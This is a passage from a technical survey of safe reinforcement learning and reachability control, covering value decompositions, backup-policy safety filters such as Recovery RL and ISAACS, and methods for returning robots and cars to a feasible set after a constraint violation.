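They prove that solving two simpler problems gives its exact solution. The first computes the avoid-only value $V_h$. The second is an ordinary reach-avoid problem with $\max\{\ell(s),V_h(s)\}$ as the target function, so arrival counts only where the system can stay safe afterwards. If the car enters its strip 3 m from the wall at 10 m/s, its arrival doesn't count, because it needs 5.5 m to stop and so $V_h=5.5-3=2.5$. At 7 m/s it needs only 2.8 m, so its arrival counts.

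The same approach works for visiting two targets in either order. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the values for reaching each target alone, the combined problem is a single reaching problem with the target function

$$\min\big\{\max\{\ell_1,V_2\},\ \max\{\ell_2,V_1\}\big\}.$$

Reaching one target therefore counts only where the system can still reach the other.

These tasks need a policy with memory. If a robot stands between two targets, the right direction depends on which one it has already visited, and its position doesn't contain that information. Sharpless and colleagues add two numbers to the state and prove that no further information about the past can improve the best policy. For two targets, the numbers are the lowest values of $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ so far. For reach-always-avoid, they are the lowest $\ell$ and the highest $h$ so far.

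Their algorithm, DOHJ-PPO, learns the simpler values and the combined one together. It starts the practice runs for the simpler problems in states that the combined policy visits, so that the simpler values are accurate in those states. Sharpless and colleagues compared it with ten other methods on a hopping robot, an F-16, a Safety Gym robot and a simulated cheetah, with 1,000 test runs per task. DOHJ-PPO had the highest or second-highest success rate on every task. Most of the other methods often achieved one of the two aims, but few achieved both on the harder tasks.

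The theorems assume deterministic dynamics, so Sharpless and colleagues also tested the methods with random noise added to the cheetah's speeds. On the two-target task, DOHJ-PPO's best success rate was at least 15% above the next method's at every noise level. On the reach-always-avoid task, it led at every noise level except the highest, where all the methods did equally badly. The curves show the best of three training runs, so they don't show how reliably training succeeds.

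An opponent or a worst-case disturbance makes combined tasks harder to split into separate ones. Without one, the value of "do A or B" is the smaller of the two separate values. Hirsch and colleagues give a counterexample to this rule when there is a disturbance. A point starts at −2 on a line. The controller can push it right at up to 1 unit per second, and the disturbance can push it either way at the same speed. Within four seconds, the point must either visit the interval between −1 and 1 or finish below 1.

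The disturbance can keep the point out of the interval by always pushing left, or make it finish at 2 or beyond by always pushing right, so neither aim can be guaranteed on its own. But a point that starts at −2 and finishes at 1 or beyond must cross the interval, so the combined task always succeeds.

Hirsch and colleagues therefore define a *generalised reach-avoid* task. The system must either reach a target by a final time or be in a given set at that time, and it must satisfy the constraint until it does one or the other. One differential equation covers this task and five standard ones, including staying safe, reaching a target and reach-avoid. Changing the equation's inputs recovers each standard task. For example, setting the target function to $+\infty$ means the system can never succeed by reaching the target early.

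The final set can also link one task to the next if it contains the states from which the system can complete the later task. In one example, the task was for either a fast warehouse robot to reach a shelf within 60 seconds or a slow one to reach it within 40. The slow robot could not arrive in time and was blocking the fast one, so the computed controller moved it out of the way. The method covers only tasks with a fixed end time, and it does not reduce the computation needed to solve the equation for systems with many state variables.

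*Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) extends both of Sharpless and colleagues' decompositions to systems with an opponent. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) handles any number of targets in any order. Its algorithm solves one reach-avoid problem for every non-empty subset of the targets, so three targets require 7 problems and ten require 1,023.

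## Backup policies that take over before a violation

The methods in the last two sections build the constraint into the task policy. Another design lets the task policy ignore the constraint and adds a second policy that can overrule the task policy. Papers often call this second policy a "recovery policy", but they use the name for two different jobs. A *backup policy* acts near the edge of the feasible set, while a violation is still avoidable, and a *return policy* acts after the system has left the set. Recovery RL, the best-known method with "recovery" in its name, trains a backup policy.

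### The switching rule

A *safety filter* checks each action that the task policy proposes and replaces it if it looks unsafe. Ganai and colleagues give the general form in their survey. With the signs used here, a safety critic $Q_h$, a backup policy $\pi_b$ and a margin $\varepsilon\ge 0$, the filter chooses

$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{task}}&\text{if }Q_h(s,a_{\text{task}})\le-\varepsilon,\\ \pi_b(s)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

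If the value is exact and the backup policy always takes the safest action, a system that starts in the largest feasible set never leaves it under this rule, even if the task policy is random. When the filter accepts an action, $Q_h\le 0$, so the next state is also in the set. When it rejects an action, the backup policy acts, and by the Bellman equation the value cannot rise, so the system still stays in the set.

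Suppose the simulated car starts 20 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, and its task policy always coasts. With $\varepsilon=0$, the filter lets the car coast until it is 6 m away. Another coasting step would leave it 5 m away, and it needs 5.5 m to stop, so the backup policy brakes fully for five steps. The car is then 2 m away at 5 m/s and needs 1.5 m to stop. The filter allows one more coasting step, and then the backup policy brakes the car to a stop exactly at the obstacle.

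*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) uses the value of the current state in the rule instead of the value of the proposed action. It typically sets the margin slightly above zero to allow for numerical errors and control delays. In discrete time, the margin must also cover one full step of the task policy. At 5.6 m and 10 m/s, the car's value is −0.1, so a filter with a margin of 0.05 would let it coast to 4.6 m, where a crash is certain. The action-based rule avoids this because it evaluates the coasting step before the car takes it.

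### Recovery RL

Earlier filters of this kind needed a model of the dynamics or an exact description of the constraint. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) learned both the switch and the backup policy from data. Its critic is the constraint decay function with the action as an additional input, so it estimates the discounted probability of a violation under the combined policy, including the filter's interventions. The filter accepts a proposed action if the estimated probability for that action is at most a threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$.

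The critic needs examples of violations, and Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these before the task policy started learning. In the navigation tasks, a simple controller drove the robot into the nearest obstacle from many starting points. For one maze, this gave 10,000 transitions, 1,163 of which contained a violation. They first trained the critic and the backup policy on these data, then kept updating both while the task policy learned.

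The two backup policies tested both aim to lower the critic's risk estimate. One is a network that outputs an action directly. The other uses a learned model of the dynamics to plan 5 to 15 steps ahead, choosing the actions with the lowest total estimated risk.

The discount factor and the threshold determine how early the filter can intervene. If a violation is certain in $N$ steps, an exact critic gives $\gamma^N$. In the maze, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}=0.15$, so the filter intervenes at most two steps before a certain violation. The settings for the other tasks give limits of three to eight steps.

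This can be enough for a robot that stops almost at once, as in two of the navigation tasks, where the action sets the speed directly. It would not be enough for the braking car. If the car coasts from 6 m at 10 m/s, it will crash on the ninth step even if it then brakes fully. At the maze's settings, the risk is $0.5^9\approx 0.002$, so the filter would let the car coast.

### Relabelling the task policy's actions

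When the filter replaces an action, the training data no longer show what follows from the task policy's proposal. Suppose the task policy proposes coasting at 6 m and the backup policy brakes instead. If the data record only the braking, the task policy may keep proposing to coast without learning what follows.

Recovery RL therefore stores the proposed action with the outcome of the executed one. With the reward $-a^2$, the car's record would show that coasting at 6 m led to 5 m at 9 m/s and a reward of −100. The car alone would not behave this way, but the car with its filter does, and the task policy controls that combined system. The critic and the backup policy still learn from the executed action.

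In a simulated task where a robot arm had to lift a block without toppling its neighbours, the method rarely succeeded without relabelling. It also performed much worse without the initial training on violations, while freezing the critic and backup policy after that training reduced its performance less. The method still worked well with 1,000 of the 20,000 recorded transitions, but not with fewer.

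### What the experiments found

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. They scored each method by dividing its total successes by its total violations, after adding one to both totals. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method, depending on the task. The five earlier safe methods often had about as many successes but many more violations. In the two block-lifting tasks, only the version of Recovery RL whose backup policy planned with a model clearly beat the earlier methods.

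The physical test used a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to move its instrument to within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Its only input was small images from an overhead camera. Over three training runs, Recovery RL's ratio of task successes to constraint violations was about three times that of the next best method.

For each task, they also recorded how often the backup policy was already active when a violation happened. The table leaves out two navigation tasks with almost no violations.

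| Task | Backup policy without a model | Backup policy with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

A high percentage means that the critic usually detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the backup policy could not prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the filter could alert a human supervisor instead. On the surgical robot, however, the backup policy was never active at a violation, so the critic had failed to detect the danger every time and the filter would not have alerted a supervisor.

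### Reachability as the switch in a racing simulator

In *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021) introduced SAGE, which uses a reachability value to decide when the backup policy takes over, instead of a risk learned from a 0/1 signal. SAGE learns this value with Fisac's rule from the car's speed and an onboard camera image compressed to 32 numbers. Training also requires the distance to the edge of the road. The camera-image filters described in the section on recorded data later used the same kind of switch inside a world model.

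The task policy earns reward for driving fast. A learned backup policy takes over when the critic predicts that the car will come within 3 m of the road's edge. This margin is roughly the length of the car because the distance is measured from the rear axle.

Chen and colleagues also tried a fixed backup policy, calculated from a simplified car model, that brakes as hard as possible and steers towards the centre of the track. At first, the car completed nearly 80% of a lap with this policy, compared with about 5% without a filter. But as the task policy learned to drive faster, the same manoeuvre made the car lose grip and spin. The simplified model does not include loss of grip, so the fixed policy was safe only at low speeds.

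The table shows the share of a 3.8 km lap that each version completed after training, averaged over five training runs, with the spread between runs.

| Version | Lap completed |
|---|---|
| No filter | 62% ± 39 |
| Fixed backup policy, 3 m margin | 26% ± 11 |
| Fixed backup policy, 4.2 m margin | 49% ± 42 |
| SAGE, 3 m margin | 80% ± 23 |

The difference between SAGE and the version without a filter is weak evidence because results varied so much between runs. The fixed backup policy's failure is more informative because Chen and colleagues identified its cause. SAGE's backup policy kept learning while the task policy became faster, and it recovered more smoothly from states near the edge.

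### What a learned value breaks

The argument that the switching rule is sound depends on the filter's boundary being exact. Discounting alone puts the learned boundary too close to the obstacle. With Fisac's rule at $\gamma=0.99$, the filter may let the braking car coast at 10 m/s until it is 5.3 m from the obstacle, and the backup policy then takes over when a crash is already unavoidable. A margin larger than the critic's error can correct this, but that error is usually unknown.

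Delays also make the switch late. If the brakes respond one step after the filter's decision, the car travels an extra metre at 10 m/s and three extra metres at 30 m/s. A fixed margin is therefore either too small at high speed or unnecessarily large at low speed. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) states that safe switching needs enough lead time for sensing and switching delays, and rules for returning control without excessive switching.

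Excessive switching happens because the backup policy moves the system slightly away from the boundary and the task policy moves it straight back. Errors in the critic can make this worse by changing the decision between neighbouring states. Requiring a larger margin before control returns to the task policy can reduce this switching. For the braking car, however, full braking from 6 m keeps the value at −0.5, so if the rule required −1, the task policy would never regain control, even after the car had stopped.

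A filter can also change the proposed action as little as possible instead of replacing it. At 6 m and 10 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² for one step is enough to keep the car feasible, although it must then brake fully. *Physical AI* describes how to use a barrier function to find the smallest change. *Safety with Agency* (2025) does this for human racing drivers, because a filter that replaced their actions would suddenly take control of the car from them.

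The task policy can also learn to rely on the filter. If it is rewarded for speed and isn't penalised for interventions, it has no incentive to learn to brake. It can drive at full speed towards every obstacle and leave the braking to the backup policy. The system then spends much of its time near the boundary, where small errors in the critic matter most, and the task policy is dangerous without the filter. Relabelling doesn't prevent this by itself, since it trains the policy to expect the intervention. The policy learns to avoid interventions only if they reduce its reward, as hard braking does when the reward includes a $-a^2$ term.

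### Simulating a fixed backup policy

A filter doesn't need a learned value if it has a model of the dynamics and a backup policy that it can simulate quickly. Before accepting an action, the filter simulates that action for one step and then the backup policy until the system reaches a state where it can stay safely, such as a standstill. If the simulation contains no violation, the filter accepts the action. Otherwise it follows the backup policy.

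If the model is exact and the backup policy is safe from the starting state, the system never violates the constraint. The filter accepts an action only if it has simulated a safe continuation from the resulting state. If the filter rejects all later proposals, the system follows that continuation. The backup policy does not have to be optimal, and the method does not require computing the largest feasible set.

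Relying on a backup policy limits the system to that policy's own feasible set. For example, the simulated car may coast at 10 m/s until it is less than 6.5 m away if the backup is full braking, but it must stop coasting at 11.5 m if the backup is half-strength braking. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review, compares three filters built on backup policies by the sets of states in which they don't override the task policy.

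The simulation must also run until the backup policy has finished, which takes 20 steps for half-strength braking from 10 m/s. Long simulations are slow for a complicated robot, especially when the backup policy is itself a planner.

### A walking robot with a short plan

In *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion*, Zheng, Sood and colleagues (2026) move the long simulations to training. Their simulated four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, walks towards a box at 1.5 m/s and has to keep 2 cm away from it. Its planner tries 2,048 action sequences at a time and refines the best ones. Each plan covers only ten steps, or 0.2 seconds, in which the robot travels about 30 cm.

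The backup policy is a slower planner that looks 50 steps ahead. Zheng and colleagues simulated it from the states where ten-step plans ended, then trained a critic to predict the worst clearance, which is the backup policy's reachability value. The training loss penalises overestimating clearance five times as heavily as underestimating it. When the robot runs, it searches for ten-step plans that keep the required distance throughout and end in a state from which the critic predicts the backup policy can stay safe.

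The table compares this planner with an ordinary one in 50 randomised trials.

| Planner | Trials with a collision | Trials with 2 cm clearance throughout | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 10 steps | 98% | 0% | 31 ms |
| Ordinary, 20 steps | 68% | 20% | 114 ms |
| Ordinary, 50 steps | 58% | 22% | 273 ms |
| With critic, 10 steps | 0% | 98% | 100 ms |

Adding a one-step barrier condition to the ordinary ten-step planner reduced collisions only to 96%. But the new planner also discards unsafe plans whenever it has better ones, while the ordinary planner only ranks plans by cost. When Zheng and colleagues kept the critic but used penalties instead of discarding plans, 20% of trials ended in a collision. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement comes from the critic alone.

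Zero collisions in 50 trials is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to 5.8%, at 95% confidence. The planner takes 100 ms per decision, which is too slow for a robot that acts every 20 ms. With a quarter of the samples and one round of refinement instead of two, it averaged 19 ms per decision and avoided a collision in the one manoeuvre tested.

Zheng and colleagues prove that the backup policy stays inside its exact feasible set under the model's dynamics. This guarantee does not extend to the robot, because its critic is approximate and because it follows the least bad plan, instead of switching to the backup policy, when no plan passes the test. A model error would affect both the ten-step plan and the critic's training data. If the real floor were more slippery than the simulated one, the critic could rate states as safe even though the robot can't avoid the box from them.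 Zheng and colleagues leave model uncertainty to future work.

### Checking every allowed disturbance

ISAACS accounts for model error by including in its model a disturbance $w$ that may take any value in a set $W$. During training, one network learns a backup policy while another learns disturbances that make that policy fail. The disturbance network updates more often, so it can respond to the current backup policy. The backup policy also trains against disturbance networks saved from earlier rounds, which makes it less likely to adapt to only one.

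This training does not make either network optimal, and a weak opponent makes a simulation too optimistic. Hsu and colleagues therefore use the learned backup policy only to propose a path, and check the path against all disturbances in $W$:

1. The filter simulates the task policy's action for one step and the backup policy for the next $H$ steps, without any disturbance.
2. It adds a simple feedback controller that steers the system back towards this path. For every step, it calculates a region that contains all the deviations that disturbances could cause.
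3. It accepts the action if no region touches the failure set and the feedback never exceeds the limits on the controls.

The regions follow the recursion

$$R_{k+1}=A_kR_k\oplus B_kW\oplus E_k.$$

The matrix $A_k$ carries earlier deviations forward, $B_k$ converts disturbances into new deviations, and $E_k$ accounts for the error from linearizing the dynamics near the path. The symbol $\oplus$ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other.

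If the filter rejects an action, the system uses the feedback controller to follow the last accepted path. Hsu and colleagues prove that an accepted path keeps the system safe for at least $H+1$ steps under any disturbance in $W$. The guarantee lasts forever if the regions also end inside a set where a known controller can keep the system safe despite the disturbances.

The test of the filter used a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough for a grid solution. The grid solution supplied the worst-case disturbance. The test used 395 starting states from which the learned backup policy could stay safe but the task policy alone would violate a constraint.

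| Basis for accepting an action | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|
| Sign of the critic | 94% |
| Critic with a margin of 0.05 | 100% |
| Simulation against the learned disturbance | 99% |
| Check of all disturbances, 50 steps | 100% |

The critic's false-safe rate was 1.4%, but 6% of the runs that relied on its sign had a violation. One likely reason is that the task policy kept pushing the car towards the boundary. The margin of 0.05 removed the violations, but someone has to choose it by hand, and it does not guarantee safety. Both the margin and the full check made the filter intervene more often than simulation against the learned disturbance did.

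The starting states exclude those from which the backup policy itself fails. Against the worst disturbance, it failed from 10.4% of the states that the grid solution classified as feasible. In 12% of the states where it failed, simulation against the learned disturbance wrongly predicted success, so the full check is useful even after adversarial training. *MAGICS* (2024) later introduced a training method that provably converges locally, but the proof does not certify the trained policy at every state.

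The check is reliable only if the set $W$ covers the disturbances that actually occur. Suppose the braking car's filter allows for a loss of up to 2 m/s² of braking, but a wet road takes away 5 m/s². The car then leaves the calculated regions and the guarantee no longer applies. Enlarging $W$ to cover the wet road solves this, but the filter then requires 10.5 m at 10 m/s even on a dry road, where 5.5 m would be enough. Ganai and colleagues describe two earlier filters, from 2014 and 2018, that estimated the disturbances from observations instead of fixing them in advance. Such a filter could allow the shorter distance on a dry road, but it would have to detect a wet one before the car came within 10.5 m.

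## Returning to the feasible set after a violation

A return policy takes over after the system has left the feasible set. Recovery is sometimes impossible by then, as when a car has hit a wall, but a drone that has risen above its altitude limit can descend again.

### Where return is possible

Let $D$ be the set of irreversible failures, such as crashes. The *recoverable set* contains the states from which some policy can reach the largest feasible set without entering $D$:

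$$S_r=\{s:\ \text{for some }\pi\text{ and }t,\ s_t\in S_f\ \text{and}\ s_k\notin D\ \text{for all}\ k\le t\}.$$

This is a reach-avoid set whose target is the feasible set. Viability theory has a similar concept, the *capture basin*. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) defines it as the set of states from which a system can reach a target set in finite time.

Suppose a level quadrotor must stay below 1.5 m in a room with a ceiling at 2.5 m. If it is climbing at $v$ m/s and cuts its motors, it rises another $v^2/19.6$ metres before gravity stops it. At 1.4 m, it can respect the limit if it is climbing at up to 1.4 m/s. Between 1.4 and 4.6 m/s, it will break the limit but can come back down, so the state is infeasible but recoverable. At higher speeds, it hits the ceiling.

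If every violation is irreversible, the recoverable set is no larger than the feasible set, because a system outside the feasible set must violate a constraint before it can return. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) studies this case. Its failure set is absorbing, so a system that enters it never leaves, and every trajectory that leaves the viability kernel fails in finite time.

### Why minimising the worst violation is not enough

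Outside the feasible set, the method of Yu and colleagues minimises the largest future value of $h$. Ganai and colleagues object that this does not ensure a return, even where one is possible. Consider two paths with violations of

$$2,1,1,1,\dots\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2,0,0,0,\dots$$

Both have a maximum of 2, but only the second returns.

In a state with $h=1$, the reachability value is at least 1 whatever the policy does, because the maximum includes the current state. Staying at $h=1$ forever and returning to the feasible set immediately therefore have the same value, even if the policy chooses again at the next step. Fisac's discounted rule also gives both options a value of 1. A policy can thus minimise the worst violation from every state and never return to the feasible set.

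### Accumulated cost can lead back

A sum of violations does distinguish the two paths, because staying outside keeps adding to it. In infeasible states, RESPO minimises the discounted sum of violations. Ganai and colleagues prove that this leads back to the feasible set if some policy can reach its own feasible set in a finite number of steps, $k$. The proof also requires deterministic dynamics, an infinite time horizon, and a discount factor close enough to 1.

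Let $H_{\max}$ be the largest possible violation and $H_{\min}$ the smallest one above zero. Returning costs at most $k$ violations of size $H_{\max}$. If a path that never returns has at most $w$ steps from one violation to the next, it costs at least $H_{\min}$ every $w$ steps. The return is therefore cheaper if

$$H_{\max}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}\;<\;H_{\min}\,\frac{\gamma^w}{1-\gamma^w}.$$

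As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the left-hand side approaches $kH_{\max}$ while the right-hand side grows without limit, so the inequality eventually holds. For $\gamma$ near 1, it is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}>k\,w\,\frac{H_{\max}}{H_{\min}}.$$

Long or severe return routes therefore need a discount factor closer to 1, as do routes that compete with rare or mild violations outside.

This matters for a third path, which starts with a violation of 2, rises to 5 for three steps, and then returns. The drone might have to take such a path if an obstacle below forces it to climb before it can descend.

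| Violations | Largest | Steps outside | Sum, γ = 0.9 | Sum, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1, … | 2 | no end | 11 | 101 |
| 2, 0, 0, 0, … | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 5, 5, 5, 0, … | 5 | 4 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

If the direct return is unavailable, staying outside is better under the discounted sum at $\gamma=0.9$, and returning is better at $\gamma=0.99$. The two options are equal at $\gamma^3=0.8$, or $\gamma\approx 0.928$. The inequality from the proof requires a $\gamma$ of about 0.949, because it assumes the largest violation at every step of the return.

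Even $\gamma=0.99$ can be too low. If the violation of 5 lasts 30 steps instead of three, the best policy returns to the feasible set only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.9926, where $\gamma^{30}=0.8$. At $\gamma=0.99$, it would stay outside forever to avoid a detour of three seconds (with steps of 0.1 s).

The argument also works only if $H_{\min}$ is positive, and in many continuous systems it isn't. If the violation halves at every step, as in 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, the system never returns, but the violations never sum to more than 4. The detour through 5 has a larger discounted sum than that at $\gamma=0.99$, and its undiscounted sum is 17, so no discount factor close to 1 makes the detour the better choice. Adding a fixed penalty to every violating step, however small the violation, solves this problem.

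The infinite horizon also matters, because crashing can be optimal if it ends the run. Suppose a crash has a violation of 10. At $\gamma=0.99$, the path that starts with a violation of 2 and then crashes has a discounted total violation of 11.9, less than the detour's 16.7. *Safe Value Functions* keeps the horizon infinite by moving a failed system into a state it can never leave. If that state has a violation of 10 at every step, the total for the crashing path rises to 992.

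### Depth or duration

The largest violation measures the *depth* of an excursion, and the number of steps outside measures its *duration*. In the table, staying outside at 1 gives a smaller depth than the detour but a longer duration. The sum trades depth against duration at a rate that depends on the discount factor.

Control theorists call minimising the time spent in violation the *time crisis problem*. *Second-order analysis for the time crisis problem* (2019) derives conditions that a solution must satisfy. Counting violating steps favours a return to the feasible set over permanent violation at any discount factor, because the count stops growing once the system returns. But each violating step counts the same, whether the violation is 5 or 0.01.

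The right choice depends on how the harm arises. A single very high temperature can destroy a battery, so the depth of the violation matters most. A drone in airspace reserved for aircraft runs a greater risk the longer it stays, whether it is 10 m or 50 m above its limit. In ecology, *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience* (Martin, 2004) uses viability theory to define a lake's resilience by the cost of restoring it.

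### Setting a deadline

A controller can require the violation to shrink at a given rate, rather than penalize staying outside the feasible set more than returning to it. The barrier condition $B(s')\le(1-\alpha)B(s)$ does this, but it doesn't guarantee a return in a finite number of steps. With $\alpha=0.1$, a violation of 2 must fall below 0.01 within 51 steps, but it may never reach zero.

The safety index of Ma and colleagues limits the recovery time because it must fall by at least $\mu$ per step. From a value of 2 with $\mu=0.1$, it reaches zero within 20 steps if an action that achieves this decrease always exists. Some systems have no such action. For example, a drone climbing above its altitude limit has to stop rising before it can descend.

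In continuous time, a fractional power gives a deadline. If the controller enforces

$$\dot B\le -p\,B^{q},\qquad p>0,\quad 0<q<1,$$

then $B$ reaches zero within

$$\frac{B(0)^{1-q}}{p(1-q)}.$$

With $q<1$, the required speed falls more slowly than the violation, so $B$ reaches zero in finite time, whereas with $q=1$ the speed falls in proportion to the violation and $B$ may approach zero without ever reaching it. Adding a second term with a power above 1 speeds up the return from deep violations and gives a single time limit that holds however large the initial violation is.

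These limits are only upper bounds, and controllers built on them often return early by acting harder than necessary. Chen, Cassandras and colleagues (2026), in *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking*, choose the return time $T$ exactly. They prescribe a schedule $P(t)$ that falls from the initial violation to zero at time $T$, and require

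$$\dot B\le\dot P+\alpha(P-B).$$

This keeps the violation at or below the schedule. If the controller holds the condition with equality, the violation follows the schedule exactly and reaches zero at $T$. The designer can choose the shape of the schedule, for instance to minimise braking.

In their first test, a car drove at 20 m/s, 20 m behind another car moving at 15 m/s. The required gap was 1.8 s times the following car's speed, or 36 m, so the initial violation was 16 m. All the controllers had to restore the gap within 15 s. The exact-time controller used about 25% less control effort than the one with a fractional power and about 65% less than the one with two powers.

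In this comparison, an early return counts as wasted effort. The exact-time controller uses less effort partly because it leaves the car too close for the full 15 s, while the other two restore the gap sooner. If the danger grows with time spent too close, their extra braking makes the car somewhat safer.

### Deadlines the brakes cannot meet

No barrier condition can make a system return faster than its actuators allow. Suppose the following car can brake at up to 4 m/s², the limit in the second test by Chen and colleagues. Under full braking, its violation after $t$ seconds is

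$$16-2.2\,t-2\,t^2,$$

which reaches zero after 2.3 s. The car closes in on its leader during the first 1.25 s, but its required gap shrinks faster than the actual one. A deadline of 2 s is impossible for any controller.

Some deadlines can be met only with the right recovery schedule. For the violation to fall linearly to zero in 5 s, it must fall at 3.2 m/s from the start, which requires braking at 4.6 m/s². A schedule that starts at 2.2 m/s and speeds up to 4.2 m/s meets the same deadline without braking harder than 4 m/s². This is why Chen and colleagues optimise the shape of the schedule within the control limits.

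In their second test, Chen and colleagues simulated automated cars in a roundabout with three entries. A car that moves from one segment to the next may already be too close to a car it has to merge with. The controller then has to restore the gap before the other car reaches the merging point. They counted the time steps per car in which no order of merging was free of conflicts. A better schedule reduced this count but did not bring it to zero. In balanced traffic, the average was 0.54 with an ordinary barrier condition, 0.23 with a fractional power and 0.16 with the exact-time method. In heavy traffic, the last two tied at 0.21.

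### A time budget for each excursion

A deadline can also apply every time the system leaves the set. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses *τ-recurrent* sets, which trajectories may leave as long as they come back within time $\tau$. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Timed Recovery Safe Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, enforce this with a timer $\eta$ that counts the time spent outside. The violation must satisfy

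$$h(s)\le\kappa(\tau-\eta),$$

where $\kappa>0$ sets the depth allowed. At first the system may exceed the limit by up to $\kappa\tau$, but this allowance shrinks to zero as the timer approaches $\tau$.

The rule therefore limits both the size and the duration of a violation. With $\tau=4$ steps and $\kappa=2$, the allowed violation is 8, 6, 4, 2, then 0. The path 2, 5, 5, 5, 0 returns to the feasible set in time but breaks the rule at its third step, where the violation is 5 and the rule allows only 4.

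When the system returns to the feasible set, the timer decays exponentially at a rate $\lambda$ rather than resetting, so a system cannot spend nearly all its time outside and clear the timer with brief returns. After 3 s outside and 1 s inside, with $\lambda=1$ per second, the timer is still at 1.1 s.

Luo and colleagues designed the rule for optimisation, where the state is a candidate solution that moves downhill on an objective. Leaving the feasible set can be useful there because the set may consist of separate pieces. A controller that never allows a violation would keep the state in the piece where it started, even if the best solution were in another.

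Their proof assumes that, from every violating state, some direction reduces the violation and the system can move in that direction as fast as necessary. Neither assumption holds for most robots. If the quadrotor is at 1.4 m and climbing at 3 m/s, it spends at least 0.54 s above its limit, so it cannot meet a time budget of half a second.

### Returning to a policy that already works

Often the system already has a good policy that is safe from most states, so a return policy only has to bring the system back to those states. Guan and Li (2026) apply this idea to a trained driving policy $\pi$ in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*. Their recoverable set contains the states outside the policy's feasible set $S_f^\pi$ from which another policy can bring the car safely into $S_f^\pi$.

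"Safely" here means without any violation, because a collision or leaving the road ends the run. The car therefore returns from states where following $\pi$ would inevitably lead to a violation, before one occurs. In the terms used so far, Guan and Li train a backup policy, although they train it to return the car to a feasible set.

They define a function $G$ that satisfies

$$G(s)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }s\in S_f^\pi,\\0&\text{if }s\text{ is unsafe},\\ \beta\,\max_a G(s')&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

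with a discount factor $\beta$ below 1. If the quickest safe return takes $N$ steps, then $G=\beta^N$, and if no safe return exists, $G=0$. The recursion is a contraction.

Guan and Li prove that choosing the action with the highest next $G$ returns the car to the feasible set in the fewest possible steps from every recoverable state. This holds because $\beta^N$ is largest when $N$ is smallest, and after the best first action, the quickest return from the next state is one step shorter.

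If the original policy is half-strength braking, the simulated car at 8 m and 10 m/s has $G=\beta^3$, because three steps of full braking bring it into that policy's feasible set. From 5.5 m, the car returns only when it stops, after ten steps, so $G=\beta^{10}$. Below 5.5 m, $G=0$.

In this example, the original policy's feasible set and its recoverable set together make up the largest feasible set, but this is not always true. Guan and Li describe a motorway with a slip road, where the original policy keeps the car in its lane only near the centre of the main road. From some states on the slip road, another policy could keep the car safe forever, but the car cannot get back to the states where the original policy is safe.

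The same recursion would also cover returns after a violation if $G$ were zero only at irreversible failures. It would find the fastest return regardless of how severe the violations are along the way, so it would rank the path 2, 5, 5, 5, 0 above a milder path that takes one step longer.

### The driving results

The edited policy adds a learned correction to the original policy's output. A gate turns the correction on when one network estimates that the car has left the original policy's feasible set and another estimates that it can return. To reduce rapid switching, the gate turns the correction off only when the first network estimates with high confidence that the car is back. Inside the estimated feasible set, the car follows the original policy unchanged.

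Guan and Li tested the method on 1,708 simulated scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning that used the same training scenarios but changed all the original policy's weights.

| | Originally unsafe, now safe | Originally safe, still safe |
|---|---|---|
| Edited policy | 117 of 244 (48.0%) | 1,451 of 1,464 (99.1%) |
| Retrained policy | 45.5% | 871 of 1,464 (59.5%) |

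The main advantage of editing is that it preserves good behaviour. The paper describes the result as a 48% reduction in safety incidents, but the edited policy also made 13 safe scenarios unsafe, so the total fell from 244 to 140, a reduction of 43%. The comparison with retraining also favours editing, because both methods trained only on scenarios in which the original policy had failed, and nothing in the retraining helped preserve the policy's behaviour in the others.

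The gate opened in 83% of the originally unsafe scenarios, so many interventions did not prevent the failure. The results don't show how many of the remaining failures were avoidable. The theorem doesn't show this either, because it assumes exact functions and deterministic dynamics, and covers only disturbances that leave the car in a feasible or recoverable state.

In one scenario, the original policy slowed for a red light and collided with a car coming from the side. The edited policy intervened three times, for 2.1 s in total, and avoided the collision by speeding up. Removing either of the first two interventions caused a collision. Removing the third reduced the smallest distance between the cars from 53 cm to 45 cm. The other car followed its recorded path in every run, but a real driver might have reacted.

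### How experiments measure a return

Most tests of safe reinforcement learning report the number of violations or their total cost. It is hard to tell from these totals whether a system returns to safety, since twenty violating steps could be one long excursion or twenty short ones. The survey by Ganai and colleagues lists returning systems to safety after a violation as an open challenge for reachability methods.

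*CSPO* (2026) introduces measures of recovery during training, including *Time-To-Safety*, which is how quickly feasibility is restored, and the share of reward kept in the meantime. Time-To-Safety therefore measures how fast an unsafe policy becomes safe, not how fast a robot leaves an unsafe state.

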